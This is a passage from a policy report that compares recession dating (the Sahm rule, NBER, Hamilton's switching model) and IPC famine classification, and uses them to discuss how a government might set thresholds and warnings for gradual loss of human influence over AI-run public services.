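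More than two years later, the most recent peak on the NBER's list is still February 2020. The committee could still add one for 2024, but it has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the Sahm indicator was zero at the end of that month, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals on Nov. 30* (2026). The July 2024 alarm was almost certainly false. If Congress had tied stimulus payments to the rule, as Sahm had proposed, the alarm would have triggered them.

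### The same rule in 32 countries

A threshold of 0.5 points suits American data, but unemployment moves differently elsewhere. Miyahara and Betschka (2026), in *Can the Sahm rule indicator signal recession in OECD countries?*, tested the rule in 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For each country, they chose the threshold that best balanced false alarms against missed recessions, which was 0.1 points for Japan.

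To avoid counting one episode several times, they used only the first alert after at least six quiet months. They called an alert correct if a recession occurred within 12 months on either side. The OECD's summary gives these results:

- of 154 first alerts, 37% were false;
- of the correct alerts, 23% came before the recession, 29% came within a month of its start, and 48% came later;
- the rule missed 31% of recessions.

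Only about one alert in seven gave advance warning of a real recession. The rule's performance also varied a lot between countries. It detected every recession in ten countries, but it gave many false alarms in Chile, Ireland and Mexico and missed many recessions in Hungary, Iceland and Sweden.

The rule's true record could be better or worse than these figures. Miyahara and Betschka chose each threshold using the same history they tested it on, so the rule would probably do worse on future recessions. But many countries have no dating committee, and for those they used the test of two falling quarters. Some of the "false" alerts may have flagged real downturns that this crude test missed.

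### A hidden state with two values

The Sahm rule gives a yes or a no. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, proposed a method that gives a probability. It treats the economy as being in one of two states, expansion or recession, which nobody can observe directly. In its simplest form, the model is

$$y_t = \mu_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is growth in quarter $t$, $s_t$ is the hidden state, $\mu_{s_t}$ is average growth in that state, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. In each quarter there is a fixed chance that the economy switches from one state to the other. Statisticians choose the averages and the chances of switching that best explain the whole history of growth. They then work out how likely it is that a given quarter belonged to a recession.

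Suppose GDP grows by 1% a quarter on average in expansions and shrinks by 0.5% in recessions, with random variation of about 0.8 points in both. An expansion has a 5% chance of ending each quarter, and a recession has a 25% chance. After a long expansion, GDP falls by 0.5%. The probability that this first bad quarter belonged to a recession depends on what comes next:

| Growth figures available | Probability for the first quarter |
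|---|---|
| −0.5% | 23% |
| −0.5%, then +1% | 11% |
| −0.5%, then −0.5% | 53% |
| −0.5%, then −0.5% twice | 71% |

One bad quarter is weak evidence of a recession, because expansions are long and growth is noisy. The next quarter's figure makes a recession in the first quarter either unlikely or more likely than not. So Hamilton, in *GDP-Based Recession Indicator Index*, waits for one more quarter of data before publishing a probability, and he never revises it. A value above 67% marks a recession, and a later value below 33% marks its end. In the example, the first quarter would score only 53%. The second would score 85% once the third quarter's figure came out, so the index would signal a recession about six months after the first fall. The published value for the first quarter of 2026 was 7%.

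*Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* used only the figures available at each date and likewise found that waiting for one more quarter or month of data reduced the risk of a wrong call.

The model also bears on whether recessions are real events or just a label for bad years. In the version Hamilton (2005) fitted in *What's Real About the Business Cycle?*, unemployment starting at 3% reaches 5.4% within a year of a mild recession, but from 6% it falls by only 0.6 points in the first year of an expansion. He points out that if one equation with random shocks described unemployment at all times, any rule for labelling some stretches "recessions" would be arbitrary. In the data, however, the economy behaves differently during recessions, and a statistician can detect the change.

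### Why faster methods disappoint

Methods like these do well when researchers test them on past data, but some did poorly in the Great Recession. In *Identifying Business Cycle Turning Points in Real Time*, Chauvet and Piger ran 40 years of data through a switching model and found that it would have identified turning points faster than the committee, with few false alarms. According to Michaillat, another of their switching models signalled the Great Recession in January 2009, a month after the committee announced it. A different model, based on interest rates, put the probability of a recession at 50% in April 2007 but at 0.1% in August 2008, when the recession was in its eighth month.

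Michaillat built 95,832 recession indicators from unemployment and job vacancies, which statisticians barely revise, and kept only those that would have detected all 15 recessions since 1929 without a false alarm. Of these, 1,028 passed. None of the 4,356 indicators that used unemployment alone passed, so no version of the Sahm rule he tried has a perfect record over that period.

He then replayed history from 1978, using only earlier data to choose a rule at each stage. The first warning came on average 5.2 months before the committee's announcement. Certainty came 4.8 months after the recession started, while the committee took 6.3 months. Most of the committee's delay therefore seems to reflect the time evidence takes to build up, and only a small part seems to reflect excess caution.

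Across all Michaillat's tests, the rules that had given the earliest first warnings in past data did worst on episodes they hadn't seen. The replay also produced one false alarm, the same one as Sahm's rule, when the chosen rule put the probability of a recession at 100% in July 2024. Michaillat has since added that slowdown to the data and selected a new rule, which gave a probability of 0% in August 2026. The new rule has a perfect record back to 1929, but the old rule also had a perfect record until 2023.

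### What does not carry over to AI

A committee that dated losses of human influence could follow the NBER by publishing its list of data series in advance and leaving quick guesses to others. But these losses would lack three features of recessions.

The committee can be sure of a peak only after a large fall, so it is slowest when the decline is slow. It took 4 months to confirm the peak before the collapse of 2020 and 12 months for the Great Recession, whose first months were mild. A loss of influence spread over thirty years could take far longer to confirm, as it could under V-Dem's rule. The committee's main test is whether the fall would count as a recession even if recovery started tomorrow. That makes sense when recovery is likely, but a decline with a point of no return could pass that point before it met the test.

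Second, recessions end and recur. The NBER lists 34 since 1854, and those since 1945 have lasted about ten months on average. A late announcement does limited damage when the economy tends to recover anyway, and each completed recession gives researchers another case for setting thresholds. Estimating Hamilton's model requires several switches in both directions. With a single switch into decline and none out of it, the best estimate of the chance of recovery would be zero, whether recovery was impossible or just hadn't happened yet. If influence declined at the same slow pace throughout, there would be no second state for the model to detect, and any onset date would be the kind of arbitrary label Hamilton warned about.

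Third, the committee dates changes in the economy's direction and doesn't consider its level. It counts the US economy as expanding from the summer of 2009, although payroll employment didn't regain its earlier peak until May 2014. This matters little in economics, because economies normally grow and usually recover what they lost. Human influence might not recover, so a committee would have to report its level too, as with V-Dem's list of countries in decline. If an index of influence fell from 80 to 30 over twenty years and then rose to 32, the decline would be over under the NBER's convention.

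## Declaring a crisis while it unfolds: famine

Famine analysts classify hunger while it is happening, often with important evidence missing, on a scale that starts well below famine. The NBER can take a year to announce a recession because little depends on the announcement, but if famine analysts waited that long, many of the people they were trying to help would die.

The scale is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), run by a partnership of United Nations agencies, aid organisations and regional bodies. It began in Somalia in 2004 and now covers more than 30 countries. According to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), donors use it to allocate about $6 billion of aid a year.

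### Five phases

The current rules are in the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), which the IPC's website still listed in September 2026. Analysts sort households into five phases:

| Phase | Name | Typical household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | Can meet its food and other basic needs |
| 2 | Stressed | Has just enough food but struggles to pay for other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | Eats too little, or copes by selling things it needs to earn a living |
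| 4 | Emergency | Has large gaps in its food, with a high risk of malnutrition and death |
| 5 | Catastrophe | Has almost no food, even after trying everything |

An area gets the most severe phase that at least 20% of its people have reached. Suppose 5% of people are in Phase 5, 10% in Phase 4 and 25% in Phase 3. Only 15% are in Phase 4 or worse, but 40% are in Phase 3 or worse, so the area is in Phase 3.

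Phase 5 has a stricter rule for areas, where its name is Famine. An area is in famine if it passes three thresholds:

- at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, meaning dangerously thin for their height;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger combined with disease.

Analysts leave out deaths from injuries. They can also use a rate of 4 deaths per 10,000 children under five if the overall rate is slightly below 2 but within the margin of error. The area can be as small as a camp with at least 10,000 people.

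### What the death threshold means

In a population of 500,000, the threshold is 100 deaths a day, or 3,000 in a month. Surveyors usually ask households who has died over about the past 90 days. At the threshold rate, 9,000 people would die in that time.

The long period makes the estimate more precise. Suppose surveyors ask about 3,000 people and the true death rate is 2 per 10,000 per day. Over 30 days, they would expect to hear of 18 deaths, a count compatible with any rate from about 1.2 to 3.2. Over 90 days, they would expect 54, which narrows the range to about 1.5 to 2.6. Real ranges are wider because deaths cluster in the same families and villages.

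A long averaging period also delays recognition. If deaths double every four weeks, the 90-day average reaches the threshold about five weeks after the daily rate does. By then, about 250 people a day are dying in the population of 500,000.

Deaths are a late sign of famine. *Rethinking current famine classification*, an article on historical famines, describes the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, when food rations fell below subsistence level three months before deaths rose. Deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold, but because the children had been so healthy before, the rate reached only 0.5 per 10,000 per day, which would be below today's famine threshold for under-fives.

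### When evidence is missing

Analysts score each piece of evidence for reliability. To classify a famine with full confidence, they need reliable direct data on all three outcomes, plus four pieces of supporting evidence such as food prices or disease reports. If they have good data on malnutrition and deaths, they can infer how little people are eating.

War often makes such surveys impossible, so a second category requires less evidence. The manual's name for it is Famine Likely, but the Famine Review Committee, the IPC's panel of independent experts, has called it "famine with reasonable evidence" since at least 2024. According to International IDEA's *Palestine* (2025), analysts need clear evidence that an area has passed two of the three thresholds, and broader evidence that it has probably passed the third. The two categories differ only in how sure the analysts are. They describe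 equally severe conditions and call for the same immediate response.

If the evidence falls short of even this standard, analysts can ask the committee for a judgement based on everything available. Otherwise they leave the area unclassified, shown in grey on the map. In South Sudan in 2020, for example, IPC (2020) reviewers classified the western part of Pibor County but not the eastern part, for lack of data. *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine*, a timeline by the think tank CSIS, counts only five famine classifications between 2004 and August 2025, but some famines may have gone unrecorded in unclassified areas. The World Bank notes that 18 of the 65 countries and territories in this year's main report on food crises had no usable data.

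### The Famine Review Committee

In each country, a working group of officials, UN staff and aid workers agrees on the phases by consensus. That is usually enough for the lower phases, but two more groups must check a famine classification before it is published. First, experts who took no part in the analysis screen it for errors. Then the committee, which has four to six members according to FEWS NET (2024), debates how much evidence there is on food, malnutrition and deaths, and how reliable it is. The committee can confirm or reject the classification, and the IPC publishes its report.

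This separates the people who collect the evidence, who may work for organisations that need funding, from those who make the final decision. It also puts a few named people at the centre of any dispute.

### Somalia and Sudan

The UN declared famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. Checchi and Robinson, two epidemiologists, later estimated that hunger killed about 258,000 people there between October 2010 and April 2012. Aid agencies often say that about half of these deaths came before the declaration. Warnings had gone out for months, so the deaths before July mostly reflect a slow response to the less severe phases of the crisis. A declaration of famine (Phase 5) is a poor trigger for aid because by definition many people have already died.

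In the summer of 2024, the committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Darfur, Sudan. Across the country, 755,000 people, or 1.6% of the population, were in Phase 5 (World Peace Foundation, 2024). The classification was possible only because analysts looked at single camps and districts, since the national average was far below the famine threshold.

Sudan's government withdrew from the IPC in December 2024, a day before the IPC reported famine in five areas. The IPC continued its classifications, adding the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli in November 2025, but the government's withdrawal can make it harder for analysts to collect data.

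### Gaza

The committee reviewed the Gaza Strip five times in less than two years. In March 2024, it warned that famine was imminent in the north. More aid then entered, and the committee did not confirm a famine that year. On 22 August 2025, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) reported famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City:

| Governorate | Households in Phase 5 | Acutely malnourished children | Death threshold | Classification |
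|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 40% | Too little data | Too little data | None |
| Gaza | 30% | Over 15%, doubling every four weeks | Probably passed | Famine |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | 9% | Probably not passed | Emergency |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Under 15% | Probably not passed | Emergency |

All four areas had enough households in Phase 5 for a famine classification, so the outcome depended on malnutrition and deaths. The committee left North Gaza, the area with the most hungry households, unclassified, though it thought conditions there were at least as bad as in Gaza Governorate. FEWS NET (2025), a US early-warning network, said famine was possible in North Gaza.

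Israel disputed the finding. COGAT, the defence body that oversees aid deliveries to Gaza, and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) accused the committee of misusing a 15% threshold for malnutrition. The usual threshold is 30%, but it applies to surveys that compare children's weight with their height, and nobody could carry out such surveys in Gaza. Health workers had instead measured the circumference of children's upper arms, which identifies fewer children as malnourished. In earlier surveys in the Middle East, the weight-based rate was typically 1.9 times the arm-based rate, so a weight-based rate of 30% corresponds to an arm-based rate of about 16%.

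The 2021 manual already had the 15% threshold, so the committee didn't lower the standard for Gaza. Alex de Waal of the World Peace Foundation made the same point to BBC News, and added that Israel was blocking the surveys it complained were missing. But the arm measure leaves more to judgement. The committee accepts that a rate above 15% isn't enough on its own to distinguish Phase 4 from Phase 5. The children also weren't a random sample, though the true rate may have been higher because many of them were already receiving extra food.

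The evidence on deaths was weaker. By mid-August, Gaza's health ministry was reporting about six deaths a day from malnutrition. Even with only 500,000 people in Gaza Governorate, the threshold would have been 100 a day. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the threshold also covers people whom hunger made too weak to survive an infection, and the ministry mostly recorded deaths that reached a hospital. The committee inferred from the rapid rise in malnutrition and the collapse of health care that the true number was far higher. That is plausible, but nobody had measured it, and the committee used the words "reasonable evidence" to acknowledge this.

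In December 2025, two months after a ceasefire, the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

### The warnings of 2026

The main warnings of 2026 have not placed any area in Phase 5. The World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reported in May that nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in five, were in Phase 3 or worse. An IPC alert on 12 October warned of a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan, according to a press release carried by allAfrica (2026). The IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* adds that child malnutrition had already passed the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, and that child deaths in the surveyed camps had reached emergency levels.

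The IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) projects that nearly 26,000 displaced people in the city of Baidoa will be in Phase 5 between October and December. The IPC has not classified this as a famine, but says one could follow if floods are worse than expected. Schoenthaler's *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (2026) reports that on 27 November, two UN agencies listed 16 places where they expected hunger to worsen significantly within six months.

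An event count for these places would be zero, but governments and donors can act on the phases before anyone has confirmed a famine.

### Undercounting near the threshold

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* examined nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 and found that working groups understate hunger, although many donors suspect them of exaggerating it to attract money.

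The first test looked at the line between Phases 2 and 3, where an area qualifies for urgent help once 20% of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. There were 46% more assessments than expected just below the line, at 15%, and fewer than expected at 25% and 30%. If working groups had been inflating their figures, an unusually large number of areas would have been just above the line instead.

The second test compared the working groups' estimates with the household surveys they had used. These surveys measure hunger in several ways, such as how varied people's diets are and whether they skip meals. Averaging the measures gave 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the working groups had counted 226.9 million, missing more than one in five. Only about 6.5% of the missing people were due to the bunching below the 20% line, so most of the undercounting happened in areas that weren't close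 to the threshold.

The average of the surveys can be wrong, however. Local analysts may know that a measure is misleading in their area, for example because people there eat wild foods even in good years. But leaving out any one measure didn't change the result, which weakens this explanation. Working groups undercounted more when the measures disagreed with each other, so they may be cautious when they are unsure. They may also lower their figures because they expect donors to think them too high.

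An earlier evaluation, summarised by the EDGE Lab, found that IPC forecasts were neither too high nor too low on average compared with later assessments. This doesn't rule out undercounting, because the later assessments could be too low by the same amount. The undercounting study also provides little evidence about famine. It found no undercounting at Phase 4 and above, but its sample had only one case of Phase 5.

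### Why famine is not like a recession

The committee's report on Gaza came out one week after the period it covered. The IPC can be much faster than the NBER because it doesn't need to be certain and has a separate category for famines that are probably happening.

The IPC also links its phases to action. An early manual from the FAO, the UN's food agency, emphasised that the scale included Phase 3, when most people are still alive and can recover if help arrives. The link to action makes the scale useful, but it also gives many people a reason to want a particular classification. Governments may want to avoid blame for a famine, aid organisations may want funding, and donors may want to spend less. Decisions about recession dates face much less pressure of this kind.

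If a famine warning brings aid that prevents the famine, the forecast looks like a false alarm. Hope Michelson, who led the undercounting study, told UC Santa Barbara that if assessments are correct and effective, "they're always wrong". The March 2024 warning about northern Gaza may be an example, or famine may have been less close than the committee thought. Researchers could count the Sahm rule's false alarms because its alerts rarely changed the economy, but they can't count false famine warnings without estimating what would have happened without aid.

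### What phases for human influence would need

A similar scale for loss of human influence would first need a known sequence. In a famine, people run short of food, then become malnourished, and then die, so the early stages warn of the later ones. Loss of influence may not follow a fixed order, since an office can lose its trained staff while still checking every AI decision. If the order varies, a low phase may not signal a higher one.

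The scale would also need a top phase that people agree on. Opponents of the Gaza finding disputed how many people were dying, but not that 100 deaths a day from hunger would be a catastrophe. There is no similar agreement on how much lost influence would be a catastrophe.

Famines end when food and medical care arrive, but a loss of human influence might be permanent. If the top phase were defined as the point of no return, declaring it would come too late to serve as an alarm. Governments would have to commit to act at a phase equivalent to the IPC's Crisis phase, when people could still take decisions back. Independent review would have to start at that phase too, because the IPC requires it only for famine and leaves the lower phases to working groups that seem to undercount the people affected.

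Some features would carry over more easily. Analysts could classify single offices or ministries, since a national average could hide a complete loss of influence in a few of them, just as Sudan's 1.6% hid the famine in Zamzam. They could publish the underlying percentages beside each phase, so readers could see when unusually many offices were just below a threshold. They could also report their confidence separately from the severity of conditions.

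Evidence would be harder to get, because ministries and AI companies hold the records that show who made each decision and might have reasons not to share them. Under the IPC's rules, an area without enough data can get no phase, even when experts think it is as bad as anywhere else. A scale for human influence could make a refusal to share records grounds for an inspection, so that an organisation couldn't avoid a bad classification by keeping its records closed.

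## Setting an alarm for gradual loss of influence

A government that wanted an alarm for gradual loss of human influence would have to choose its thresholds without any completed case to base them on, whereas famine analysts already knew what a famine looked like when they chose theirs.

Suppose a country builds a monitoring scheme from the measures described so far. Every year, inspectors use surprise drills, planted errors and expert ratings to score each major public service from 0 (nobody can change what its AI systems decide) to 1 (people can easily overrule or replace them). The average score, which the government calls its influence index, is now 0.80. The government still has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts, and who may sound the alarm.

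### How likely is likely enough

Let $p$ be the probability that the country is heading for a serious loss of influence, $C$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss. If the government acts, it wastes $C$ with probability $1-p$. If it waits, it suffers $M$ with probability $p$. Acting has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)C < pM$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

If a miss would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the government should act once there is a 5% chance that the loss of influence is real, even though 19 in 20 alarms raised at that threshold would be false.

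*Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (Sarlin and von Schweinitz, 2017) derives the same rule for financial crises and recommends choosing the threshold before looking at the data, based only on the relative harm of missed crises and false alarms. Most early-warning models instead use whichever threshold would have worked best on past crises. Sarlin and von Schweinitz tested this practice on simulated crises unrelated to the indicators. A model fitted to 100 observations still seemed to have some skill, but this almost disappeared with 10,000 observations. A government monitoring AI would have to choose its threshold in advance anyway, because it has no past cases to fit.

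The alarm threshold depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times as bad instead of 19 times, the threshold falls from 5% to 2%. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, criticised an earlier proposal by Sarlin partly because small changes in how policymakers weigh the two errors could change its advice.

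One way to make the choice less fragile is to set a separate threshold for each action, since some false alarms cost much less than others. In this table, the costs are invented:

| Action | Cost if unnecessary | Harm prevented if necessary | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a service more closely | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Train reserve staff | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Stop handing new decisions to AI | 50 | 950 | 5% |
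| Withdraw AI from the service | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 15% would both inspect the service and train reserve staff, and neither would withdraw the AI. They would disagree only about whether to hand the AI new decisions. Like the phases of hunger, these steps let governments respond before anyone has confirmed a catastrophe.

The formula needs a probability, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The same is true of a permanent loss of influence. Forecasts are also hard to use without a time limit. In an August 2025 interview with Wilbin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who worries about gradual disempowerment, put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. If the risk is the same each year for 75 years, it is about 2%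 in any one year and 8–10% over any five years, so a 5% threshold would be crossed only over the longer period. The government should use a period at least as long as its response would take, because a warning about next year comes too late if the response takes five years.

### How permanence changes the costs

Suppose a loss of influence lowers a country's welfare by 1 point a year, and a false alarm lowers it by 1 point in total. If people recovered their influence after ten years, a miss would lower welfare by 10 points, and the threshold would be 1/11, or 9%. If they never recovered it, a miss would lower welfare by about 33 points at the 3% discount rate used earlier for lost healthy years, and the threshold would be 3%. Without discounting, a permanent loss would be infinite and the threshold would be zero, so the government would have to act on any suspicion. The formula is therefore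 useful only if the loss has a finite value.

If an alarm misses a loss of influence that a country later recovers from, the country can set a better threshold for next time, which it can't do if the loss is permanent. False alarms are usually easier to undo, since a ministry that withdrew its AI system could reinstall it a year later. But a false alarm can also do permanent harm. If the system had been diagnosing cancer, some patients would have died that year because it was unavailable.

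*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models how intelligence analysts should alert leaders. It assumes that a crisis will certainly come and that nobody can leave it afterwards. An alert that leaves too little time to respond counts as a miss, and no alert is ever false, "only premature". Applying that assumption to AI would go too far, because nobody could ever show that an alarm had been wrong. Since a loss of influence may never happen, the scheme should state in advance what would count as a false alarm. For example, the government could leave a few randomly chosen offices out of its response, and call the alarm false if their scores recovered within five years anyway.

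False alarms also reduce public trust. In simulations of flood warnings, *Socio-meteorology* (2021) found that forecasters should set a higher threshold when false alarms damage trust more than missed floods do. If lost trust raised the harm of wrongly stopping new delegation from 50 to 150, the threshold for that step would rise from 5% to about 14%.

### Why past cases can't locate the point of no return

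Dentists can estimate how much bone loss makes a tooth unsaveable because they have treated many teeth, but there are no past cases of people losing influence to AI from which to estimate a similar threshold.

Climate scientists have the same problem with tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, contrasts them with earthquakes and market crashes, where researchers can check a method against earlier events. Many climate scientists have hoped to avoid the problem by looking for slower recovery from small disturbances, as ecologists do with lakes. Lohmann gives several reasons for doubt:

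- The sign is reliable only if conditions change slowly. In a simple simulated system that Lohmann pushed past its tipping point, the warning became strong only long after the critical value.
- That result came from averaging 10,000 runs. Observers of the real world have one run, and they weaken the signal further when they subtract the underlying trend.
- Two nearly identical runs can show the same warning and then end differently, so one of the warnings is false.
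- The sign doesn't show whether a major collapse or a minor change is coming. Finding out takes a detailed model of the system, which the sign was supposed to make unnecessary.

AI use is growing fast, so these problems probably apply to it too. According to Lohmann, though, a system can stay near its old state for a while after passing the critical value, and may return if the pressure reverses in time. A late alarm could therefore still be worth sounding.

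Models of AI dependence show that human skill could collapse with little warning. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, human skill stays above 0.80 until AI capability reaches 0.80 on a scale that ends at 1. Skill then falls to 0.16 at an AI capability of 0.90, and to 0.05 at 0.95. Someone who measured only skill would think the society was healthy until shortly before the collapse. The AI capability at which skill drops depends on the model's settings, which nobody has measured for a real society.

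The point of no return could also move. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places it where rebuilding human capacity would cost so much more than continuing to use AI that no institution would rationally do it. That point would come earlier if AI improved faster or institutions delegated more to it, so a limit that was right in 2027 could be wrong by 2030.

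The government could instead set its limit at the lowest score from which people have recovered in practice. Suppose that services scoring 0.50 have switched off their AI systems and returned to normal within a year, and that nobody has tried this at a lower score. Recovery from 0.40 might be possible, but the government would have no evidence for it. This limit is cautious, and the government can change it as drills provide more evidence. Like a drill in a single office, it would still provide little evidence about whether services could recover if they all had to rebuild at once.

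### Ten years, with none to spare

If the index starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.03 a year, it will reach a limit of 0.50 in ten years.

If the government uses V-Dem's rule and confirms a decline only after a total fall of 0.1, yearly checks take four years to confirm it, because the index has fallen only 0.09 after three. Checking and publishing the findings takes another year, and passing laws, recruiting staff and replacing contracts takes five more. The response takes effect in year 10, when the index reaches 0.50.

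The alarm fails if the decline is faster or speeds up:

| Fall in the index | Reaches 0.50 | Confirmed | Published | Response takes effect | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 a year | Year 10 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 | None |
| 0.06 a year | Year 5 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 8 | 3 years late |
| 0.01 in year 1, doubling every year | Year 5 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years late |

In the last row, the index has lost only 0.07 after three years, less than in either of the other two rows. Even the result in the first row depends on the limit being right. If recovery actually became impossible at 0.60, the index would reach that level during year 7, and the response would come three years late.

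The government can calculate the lowest score at which publication and response would still finish in time:

$$\text{alarm level} = \text{limit} + \text{yearly fall} \times \text{years needed after confirmation}$$

If six years are needed, the alarm level is 0.50 + 0.03 × 6 = 0.68 for the slow decline and 0.50 + 0.06 × 6 = 0.86 for the decline of 0.06 a year. The index started at 0.80, so in the second case the alarm should have gone off before the decline began.

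Halving the required fall to 0.05 would confirm a decline earlier, saving two years in the slow decline and one in the faster one, but it would cause more false alarms. Preparing in advance would save more time. If the government had already passed the laws and trained reserve staff, and needed only two years to respond, it would have three years to spare in the slow decline and would finish exactly on time in the faster one. It would still be two years late if the decline doubled every year. Reserve training therefore has to start long before anyone has confirmed a decline, which the low threshold for that step allows.

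### One number or many warnings

An average can stay high while one essential service fails. Suppose the index gives equal weight to benefits, courts, electricity and defence, and all four start at 0.80. Over several years, judges come to sign whatever their AI system drafts, and the score for courts falls to 0.20. The other three improve to 0.90. The index falls by only 0.075, to 0.725, so it never meets the rule for a confirmed decline.

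If courts had a weight of 40% and the other three services 20% each, the index would have fallen to 0.62 and set off the alarm. A good argument for the higher weight is that people use courts to challenge the other services' decisions. But someone has to make that argument before the decline starts, and someone else could argue just as well for giving defence the higher weight. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge a related gap in their scale of human agency, which does not specify how people share influence or which decisions they can still contest.

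Averages over people or offices can also hide sudden drops. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that a person's unaided performance holds up until they have delegated a certain amount of work to AI, then drops sharply. This prediction still needs testing. Because the critical amount differs between people, the group's average could decline smoothly even if each person's performance dropped suddenly. Inspectors should therefore report how many offices have fallen below the minimum, as well as the average score.

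Financial regulators have reasons to prefer a single index. Macrosynergy's *Signaling systemic risk* describes a proposal from the European Central Bank that picks one measure for each type of financial weakness, puts the measures on the same scale and adds them up. On past data, the total would have shown vulnerability years before crises. A total is also easier for the public to follow, and random errors in the individual measures tend to cancel out. But the researchers could choose measures that had given early warning of past crises. A single index of human influence would rest on untested weights, and its failures would be hard to see.

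The alternative is a set of separate warnings, any of which can prompt an inspection. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests several, including the share of software changes and access decisions that AI tools initiate, and approval chains in which people merely ratify what AI proposes. For military systems, it suggests checking whether AI recommendations set the pace and the options until human review becomes nominal. A government could combine these with measures from earlier sections, at levels that are invented here:

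| Area | Warning that prompts an inspection |
|---|---|
| Fallback capacity | A service fails a surprise drill without AI |
| Attention | Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors |
| Agenda control | Changing the AI's shortlist changes the result in over 30% of cases |
| Concentration | One supplier serves more than half of the offices |
| Shared knowledge | Unaided test scores fall while scores with AI rise |

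In the example, the courts would fail the test for attention as soon as judges stopped noticing errors, whatever happened to electricity.

Giving each indicator its own warning increases the chance of a false alarm. If a country tracked 20 indicators and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%, assuming the errors were independent. Cutting each indicator's chance to 1% would lower this to 18%, but inspectors would miss more real declines. It would be better to let a single warning trigger only an inspection, which is cheap, and require the inspectors to confirm the problem before anything expensive happens. The index could still appear beside the warnings as a summary, as long as a high average couldn't cancel a warning.

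### When people respond to the measure

An indicator can stop working once its results have consequences, a problem often called Goodhart's law. If a court's budget depended on catching 80% of planted errors, judges might learn to recognize planted errors and still miss real ones. A ministry that feared surprise drills might keep one well-trained team for the inspectors and let everyone else's skills decline.

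Inspectors can make this harder by changing the planted errors every year and choosing the staff for each drill at random. They could also keep one measure that has no consequences for anybody and compare it with the official ones. If drill results kept improving while the time staff spent on each file kept shrinking, inspectors would have reason to re-examine the drills.

Publishing a measure can also change the thing it measures. *Why do we need social singularity?* calls this performativity, a term economists use when theories or indices help bring about what they describe. A table of how much each ministry relies on AI could have this effect. Campaigners would read it as a warning, but a finance minister might read it as an efficiency ranking and press the ministries at the bottom to use more AI. News that influence was falling could lead some citizens to organise and others to give up.

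The government could test for such effects by publishing local results in only a randomly chosen half of its regions for the first two years. If AI use then grew faster in those regions, publication would be part of the cause. The drawback is that the other regions would go without the information during that time.

### Audits and minimum human participation

RAND's planned agency audits, which would assess how an AI model affects human decision-making, are not yet in use. Boudreaux told RAND that governments, companies and researchers could run them on each new model, much as they already test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Moon and Boudreaux want the underlying benchmarks to detect when an AI system influences the outcome of a decision, shapes the options or shrinks the groups that can settle it. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards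 and Technology could measure the make-up of these groups alongside reliability and security.

Auditing one model at a time could miss a gradual decline. Suppose an audit rejects any model that would reduce people's influence by more than 2%, and 30 models in a row each reduce it by 1%. All 30 would pass, and people would have lost about 26% of their influence. An audit would need to keep a running total as well as set a limit for each model. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the make-up of these groups over time, because no single change may look catastrophic.

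They also propose measuring how far society is from their model's end state, in which one group settles every question. That distance could give false comfort, because people might lose the skills and institutions they need to reverse the trend long before one group controlled everything.

Their proposed minimum levels of human participation, such as a rule that people must hold a certain share of the seats, apply from the day they become law. Unlike with an alarm, nobody has to forecast a probability, confirm a decline or locate a point of no return, so the delays in the timing example don't arise.

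The weakness is that people can be present without having any influence, like the passive benefits official. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the abilities overseers need. A ministry could meet the minimum for years while its reviewers became less and less able to disagree with the system. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a further risk it calls "legitimacy laundering", in which formal ways to object make an institution look accountable and help it justify handing even more over to AI. A ministry might, for example, cite its human reviewers as the reason AI could safely take on harder cases.

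The rule would be stronger if reviewers counted towards the minimum only while they kept passing tests of unaided work. This would cost more, since the ministry would have to pay for their practice. It would also turn a loss of skill into a breach of the law, which is easier to act on than a falling score.

### Who could declare it

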